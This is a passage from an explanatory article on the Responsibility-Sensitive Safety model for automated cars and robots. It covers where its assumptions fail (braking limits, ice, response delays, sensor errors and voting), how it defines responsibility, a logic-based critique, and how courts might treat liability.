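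The time a robot takes to reach a stable position counts in the distance formula. If a humanoid walking at 1 m/s needs 1.5 seconds and 0.75 metres to do so, the required gap grows from 0.89 to 3.41 metres, with the same reaction time and approaching person as before. Agility has kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers, but its newer Digit 5 is meant to work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5 monitors for people nearby and can move out of the way, stop or sit down. Sitting makes sense as a proper response for a machine that could otherwise topple onto someone.

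*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. Agility is helping to write a new standard, ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance.

A humanoid may also have no safe movement left even when it is steady on its feet. A car following others can usually obey the strictest limit and thereby satisfy the rest, but a robot reaching into a crowded shelf has limits for its hands, forearms, elbows and head, and moving an elbow away from one object may push a hand into another. *Rethinking Robot Safety* (Chen, 2026) presents an algorithm for cases in which no movement satisfies every limit, and reports robust collision avoidance on a real humanoid in cluttered surroundings. However, the robot still breaks at least one limit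 in those cases, so a proof that depends on all of them no longer applies.

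## When can a vehicle that obeys the rules still crash, and who is then responsible?

The proof that a car following the rules never hits the car in front depends on assumptions about the other driver, the road, and the car's own brakes and sensors. Hasuo points out that no safety model can guarantee safety without assumptions about other vehicles.

The table shows what can happen when one assumption fails. Two cars are driving at 20 m/s, separated by the 40.4-metre safe gap from the earlier worked example. The front car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s².

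| What goes wrong | Speed at which the rear car hits the stopped front car |
|---|---|
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) |
| The rear car responds after 0.7 seconds | 7.1 m/s (26 km/h) |
| The gap is really 3 metres shorter than the sensors report | 4.9 m/s (18 km/h) |
| The front car is really 2 m/s slower than the sensors report | 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) |

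These are worst cases. If the rear car braked at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4, it would avoid every collision in the table except the one caused by its own weak brakes.

### Harder braking than expected

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than a_max,brake, and that the driver behind cannot know how hard that car can brake. Koopman and colleagues list reasons a car might exceed the limit, including new tyres or brakes fitted after it left the factory, low tyre pressure and the strength of the driver's leg. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some tyre and road materials allow harder braking. A car can also stop faster than any brakes allow if it hits a boulder that has fallen onto the road.

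Manufacturers could limit how hard every new car can brake. That would protect the drivers behind, but a strict limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes, including single-car crashes.

### Ice, slopes and worn brakes

A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip. The grip depends on the friction coefficient μ, which is high on dry asphalt and low on ice, and on how hard the car presses on the road. On a downhill slope, the car presses less hard and gravity also pulls it forward. If the slope has an angle θ, the hardest possible braking is

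g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at 3.9 m/s² on the flat but only 2.9 m/s² on a 10% descent. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it can brake at about 1 m/s² on the flat, but on the same descent gravity cancels the braking force and the car does not slow down.

Cornering also uses grip. Suppose the tyres can provide 5 m/s² in total. A car taking a bend with a 100-metre radius at 20 m/s needs 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration to stay on the road. This leaves 3 m/s² for braking, because the two accelerations are at right angles and combine as vectors.

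Koopman and colleagues calculated how much this changes the safe distance for two cars at 25 m/s. The rear car responds after half a second and may accelerate at 0.3 g until then. If the front car can brake at 1 g and the rear car at 0.6 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 0.05 g, the calculation becomes:

- The rear car covers 12.9 metres during the response time and reaches 26.5 m/s.
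- It then needs 714.3 metres to stop.
- The front car stops after 31.9 metres.
- The safe distance is 12.9 + 714.3 − 31.9 = 695.3 metres.

The distance is so long because only the rear car is on ice. When a road is equally slippery for both cars, the front car also takes longer to stop. On the wet descent, where both can brake at 2.9 m/s², two cars travelling at 20 m/s need only about 17 metres between them. The danger comes from a difference in grip, which can arise within a single lane. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on tyre tracks clear of snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

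Conditions can also change halfway through a stop. In another example, a car leaves a large gap behind the car ahead as it drives down into a steep valley. It hits ice halfway down and slides to the bottom. The car ahead has already slid through the valley and up the other side, and now slides backwards into the following car.

The car may brake less strongly than expected because its brakes are hot, wet or worn, or because its tyres are cold or have little tread. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could use its brakes from time to time to check them, but say this needs much more work.

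No car could keep a 700-metre gap at all times, so one proposal is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, such as dry and flat or icy and steep. Each set would have its own limits, and engineers would prove the car safe within them. While driving, the car would estimate which set it is in from weather reports, maps and its own sensors. It might switch to more cautious limits before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow.

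This keeps probabilities out of the proofs, but the car can still select the wrong set. If it used the dry-road distance of 40.5 metres on the ice in the example above, it could hit the stopped car at about 25 m/s, barely slower than before it braked.

### When a command arrives late

The response time in the formula has to cover the slowest response, not just the average. In a June 2026 study of cars that can use a remote server for some of their planning, Dehler and colleagues made an object appear in front of a simulated car in 500 runs and timed its reaction. In 99% of cases, the car reacted within 0.319 seconds using its own computer and within 0.450 seconds using the server.

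With the limits from the worked example, two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a gap of 34.7 metres for the shorter response time and 38.8 metres for the longer one. A car that used the server but kept only the shorter gap could hit the car in front at 5.7 m/s, or 21 km/h.

The software exceeds these times in the remaining 1% of cases. Because it runs about ten times a second, this happens about once every ten seconds on average. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle begins a tenth of a second later and is very likely to be on time. But a delay of a tenth of a second adds about 3 metres to the safe distance. They also note that heavy traffic slows such systems down, so slow cycles may come one after another when a quick response matters most. With these values, the car keeps a distance that is nearly always long enough, but the proof requires one that is always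 long enough.

Response times were longer in a real car because its sensors and object detection also take time. They were about 0.49 seconds with the car's own computer and 0.57 seconds with the server, excluding 0.3 seconds that the researchers added to make dangerous situations easier to create.

Six times during eight test drives, the situation went through the intermediate "guarded" state before becoming dangerous, which let the car prepare its own computer. In separate tests, this preparation shortened the average switch from 96 to 54 milliseconds. But four times on the road, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous, and the car had no chance to prepare.

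### Missed and misplaced objects

The rules use the positions and speeds that the sensors report. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two dangerous kinds of mistake. In a safety-critical miss, the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, usually because it failed to detect something. In a safety-critical ghost, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, so the car may brake hard for no reason while travelling at high speed with another car close behind.

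Small errors in position can matter as much as missed objects. Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s and a vehicle is standing 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane, the car must immediately start braking at 3 m/s². If the vehicle is at the side of the road, the car need not brake hard. A position error of 5 metres, about 3% of the distance, is enough to mistake one case for the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane.

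When engineers know how large the measurement errors can be, they can add a safety margin, as Kobayashi and colleagues suggest. In the worked example, suppose the measured gap may be wrong by 1 metre and the front car's measured speed by 0.5 m/s. The first error adds 1 metre to the required gap and the second adds about 1.2 metres, so the car should keep 42.6 metres instead of 40.4. A margin does not help if the sensors fail to detect the front car at all.

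*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes another approach, a version of RSS that accounts for uncertain perception by using the confidence values that detection software reports with its measurements. It compares the actions that appear safe based on the car's perception with those that appear safe based on a more accurate reference system. Any action that appears safe only from the car's perception is a possible risk. According to the review, the perception system's confidence gives a lower limit on the probability that the permitted actions are safe. This limit is useful only if the reported confidence is accurate.

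### Three sensors and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing a complete system to that standard would take more than a billion hours, the same problem that led them to reject mileage as proof of safe planning. They propose building three subsystems with different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and using a vote among them to decide whether a situation is dangerous.

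Suppose each subsystem has a probability p of missing a danger in any hour. The vote goes wrong only if at least two miss the same danger. If their mistakes are independent, any given pair fails together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the probability of a wrong vote is at most 3p². Ghosts add the same amount again. The mistakes may be somewhat related, so the formula includes a factor c for how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance:

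probability of a safety-critical mistake ≤ 6·c·p²

If c is 1 and p is one in 100,000, the result is 0.6 mistakes per billion hours, which meets the target. Engineers could then test each subsystem separately on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

The argument depends on c being small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reason that radar works well in bad weather but may produce errors around metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects well but struggle in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar may detect objects that aren't there because droplets reflect its light. The researchers add that these false detections would make the car slow down in fog, so an unnecessary emergency stop would be less dangerous.

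These examples concern the physics of the sensors, which is only one source of mistakes. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software faults can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and calibration faults can shift positions while every sensor still appears to work normally. Neural networks may also make the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concluded that we cannot assume their errors are independent, even when the networks use different data. Its experiments did not compare cameras with lidar and radar, so it provides only indirect evidence about errors shared across those sensors.

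A few shared failures would invalidate the calculation. Suppose that for every 100 dangers one subsystem misses, a second misses one of them for the same reason. With p at one in 100,000, the two fail together once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the target rate and makes c 1,000.

Testing the subsystems separately could never reveal this. Even if engineers ran all three on the same 100,000 hours of recordings, they would have a 99% chance of seeing no shared miss. They would need about 30 million hours for a 95% chance of seeing one. The method therefore reduces the testing needed for each subsystem but relies on an assumption about shared failures that is almost as hard to test as the original claim.

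Berk (2017) also analysed a majority vote between sensors and found that road testing is feasible if their errors are only weakly dependent. According to Berk (2018), measuring that dependence between different sensor technologies was a problem not yet fully solved. The three-sensor design is still a sensible way to reduce errors, but 100,000 hours of data cannot confirm the assumption behind the one-in-a-billion figure.

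### The definition of responsibility

In the model, a road user is responsible for a collision if it did not make the proper response. When nothing blocks anyone's view, at least one of the two parties in any collision is responsible, and sometimes both are.

This determines who is responsible in each case in the table at the start of this section. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the limit is 8 m/s², the front car is responsible. If the rear car has weak brakes, responds late or misjudges the gap, the rear car is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing mistakes, software bugs and burst tyres can all cause crashes for which the automated car is to blame.

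The definition of responsibility does not depend on whether anyone was careless. A car that slides on an unexpected patch of ice brakes at less than a_min,brake, so it is responsible even if nobody could have known about the ice. If a boulder falls in front of a car and stops it dead, and the car behind runs into it, the definition taken literally makes the front car responsible, because it slowed down faster than a_max,brake.

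Researchers do not always use the original definition of a proper response. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) tested a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing and counted its response as improper whenever it was closer to the pedestrian than the safe distance. Under the original rules, a car that is too close but then brakes as required has responded properly, so the same drive could pass under the original definition and fail under theirs.

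### A collision in which every action is proper

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used RSS to sort crashes by whether the car was at fault. Their method uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to cause the most likely crashes in a simulation. The agent controls how a pedestrian moves on a crossing and adds errors to the car's sensor readings. Without further guidance, it mostly found crashes that the car could not reasonably have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

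In one example, a car brakes hard as a pedestrian approaches from the side, but the pedestrian runs into its front corner. Under RSS, the car's behaviour is proper at every moment. In another, the pedestrian walks into the side of the car as it passes. The car is driving straight, so it has already met the requirement not to move sideways towards the pedestrian.

Corso and colleagues then changed the agent's reward so that a crash counted as a success only if the car had behaved improperly. The car behaved improperly at some point in every crash the agent found after that, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of them. In one, sensor errors caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping, which is much more useful for an engineer to know about than a crash in which the car behaved properly.

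The "proper" crashes are weaker evidence against RSS than they appear, because Corso and colleagues used only the basic longitudinal and lateral rules, with a response time of zero. They left out the rules on pedestrian priority and the duty to take evasive action, which might have required the car to brake earlier. But using RSS as a filter is risky, because engineers who look only for crashes with improper behaviour will overlook "proper" crashes that a more cautious car could have avoided.

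### The hidden car

Sometimes neither party in a collision is responsible. In the swerving-car case described earlier, a yellow car follows a red one on a motorway. The red car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary blue car.

Suppose the yellow and red cars are driving at 30 m/s with the safe gap of 79 metres between them. The red car swerves 10 metres before it would hit the blue one. Allowing 5 metres for the length of the red car, the yellow car is 94 metres from the blue car when the blue car first comes into view. If the yellow car accelerates for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within about 75 metres. If a wet road limits its braking to 5 m/s², it needs 111 metres, and it will crash if the next lane is full.

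The yellow car kept a safe distance and braked as required, so it is not responsible. The blue car had simply broken down. The red car responded improperly by getting too close to the blue car, but it was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it is therefore unclear whether the red car can be blamed.

They also prove that this could not happen if everyone followed the rules. The proof assumes that two cars fail to respond to each other because a third road user blocks the view between them. That road user is closer to each car than the cars are to each other, can see both, and must respond properly to both. If it does, the two hidden cars cannot end up in a situation that the rules allow them to ignore. The proof covers views blocked by a vehicle but does not mention buildings or fences, which appear in the paper's examples. For those, safety depends on the separate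 speed limits for hidden road users.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

A car could satisfy RSS and still be in many crashes, as long as others were responsible for them. For example, a car may brake at just under 8 m/s² because of a plastic bag on the road. If the driver behind is following too closely and hits the car, only that driver has broken the rules. Critics can object that RSS is designed to prevent blame, while people care about being hurt, whoever is to blame.

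The rules require a vehicle to avoid causing a crash and also to take evasive action when another driver fails to respond properly.

This answers much of the objection, but the formal duty is narrower than the plain rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can:

- **It covers only manoeuvres that prevent the collision.** In the hidden-car example, the yellow car hits the blue one at 65 km/h if it brakes at 4 m/s² and at 47 km/h if it brakes at 5. The harder braking almost halves the energy of the impact, but the rules do not require it.
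- **It never requires braking harder than a_max,brake.** This protects drivers behind, but the limit on the duty is the same when the road behind is empty. At 15 m/s, a car needs 14.1 metres to stop at 8 m/s² and 12.5 metres at 9 m/s². If it has 13 metres, only the harder braking prevents a crash, and the car has no duty to use it.
- **It applies only if the other party has failed to respond properly.** A broken-down car has not. The paper applies the duty in the hidden-car case anyway, which is sensible but goes beyond the definition.

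A manufacturer can still build a car that does more than RSS requires, and any reasonable engineer would make the yellow car brake as hard as it could. The weakness is treating compliance with RSS as sufficient proof that a car is careful.

### What happens when logicians translate the rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated some of the rules into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020). They developed the analysis further in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021).

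In the logic that engineers normally use to verify cars, whatever must happen does happen. Obligations are different because drivers can break them. For example, a driver who ought to stay behind a slow car may overtake it anyway, and then ought to return to the correct lane. Ordinary logic cannot express this second duty, because a "necessary" action that does not happen is a contradiction, from which anything follows.

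Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a version in which each action leaves some futures possible, and each future has a value. A driver ought to ensure something if it is true in every future that the best available actions leave possible. This let them compare different readings of the same rule.

The first rule, not to hit anyone from behind, could require a car to ensure that no such collision happens. Because the future is uncertain, a car can rarely guarantee this for long, so it would repeatedly break the rule in a trivial way. The rule could instead mean that a car must not deliberately cause a collision. This is easier to obey, because the car may choose any of its best actions that leave a collision-free future possible. A faster, lower-level controller then has to keep the car safe.

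The rule that right of way is "given, not taken" is incomplete. If nobody may take it and nobody has to give it, all the cars at a junction could wait forever, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty for the group as a whole to let someone go. Their first version of the rest of the rule had the odd result that a car sliding through a wet junction, unable to stop, would have a duty to make everyone else give way. They replaced that version with a duty not to proceed without right of way.

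Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did not translate the rules about limited visibility and avoidable crashes, which they considered too vague. The one-sentence versions are vague, but the RSS paper also defines both mathematically. They deliberately left out such equations so that their conclusions would not depend on how the cars move.

Their most serious criticism is that checking cars only in pairs lets a car contribute to a crash between two others. It might brake repeatedly, forcing the car behind it to brake too, until a third car hits the second. Or it might cut across two lanes and startle another driver into a collision. In their logic, a car that could refrain from bringing about a crash and chooses not to has brought it about. They conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents and needs refining.

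The examples are realistic, but the conclusion depends on how one reads the rules. The original paper checks vehicles in pairs to keep the calculation quick. It does not say that causing trouble for others is acceptable, but it contains no general duty to avoid it. Because real drivers follow too closely and overreact, a car that keeps to the rules could make such crashes more common without being responsible for any of them under those rules.

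### Would a court agree?

Eberhart and colleagues list attributing liability among the uses of RSS rules. From a recording of the gap, the speeds and the braking, an expert could calculate who failed to respond properly, and the result could be valuable evidence. But a court would not have to accept it as the verdict, and the law differs from RSS in several respects.

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a person who sues for negligence must show that the other party was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under RSS, responsibility depends only on whether a road user made the proper response, so a car that braked slightly too late is responsible even if braking on time would have made no difference. Courts can also divide fault, for example 70% to one driver and 30% to another, but RSS does not. Courts can hold a driver liable even if the vehicles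 never touched, so the red car's driver in the hidden-car case could well have to pay.

Courts may also object to behaviour that RSS permits. German traffic law forbids a driver to brake hard without a compelling reason when someone is following, so the car that braked for a plastic bag might share the blame. Following an industry standard does not rule out liability either. In the American case of *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

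RSS also assigns responsibility to a vehicle, which cannot pay damages. It does not determine which person or company is liable. If an automated car brakes too weakly, the fault may lie with its manufacturer, the supplier of its sensors, the company that maintains it or an owner who ignored a warning. In many countries, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

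A court that adopted the rules would still need numbers for them, including a limit on how hard the front car may brake. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s, 40.4 metres apart, and they crash after the front car brakes at 9 m/s². If the limit is 8 m/s², as in Intel's suggested values, the front car is responsible because it braked too hard. If the limit is 10 m/s², the figure in Germany's regulation on automated vehicles, the front car did nothing wrong, and the rear car is responsible because it should have kept a distance of 45.4 metres.
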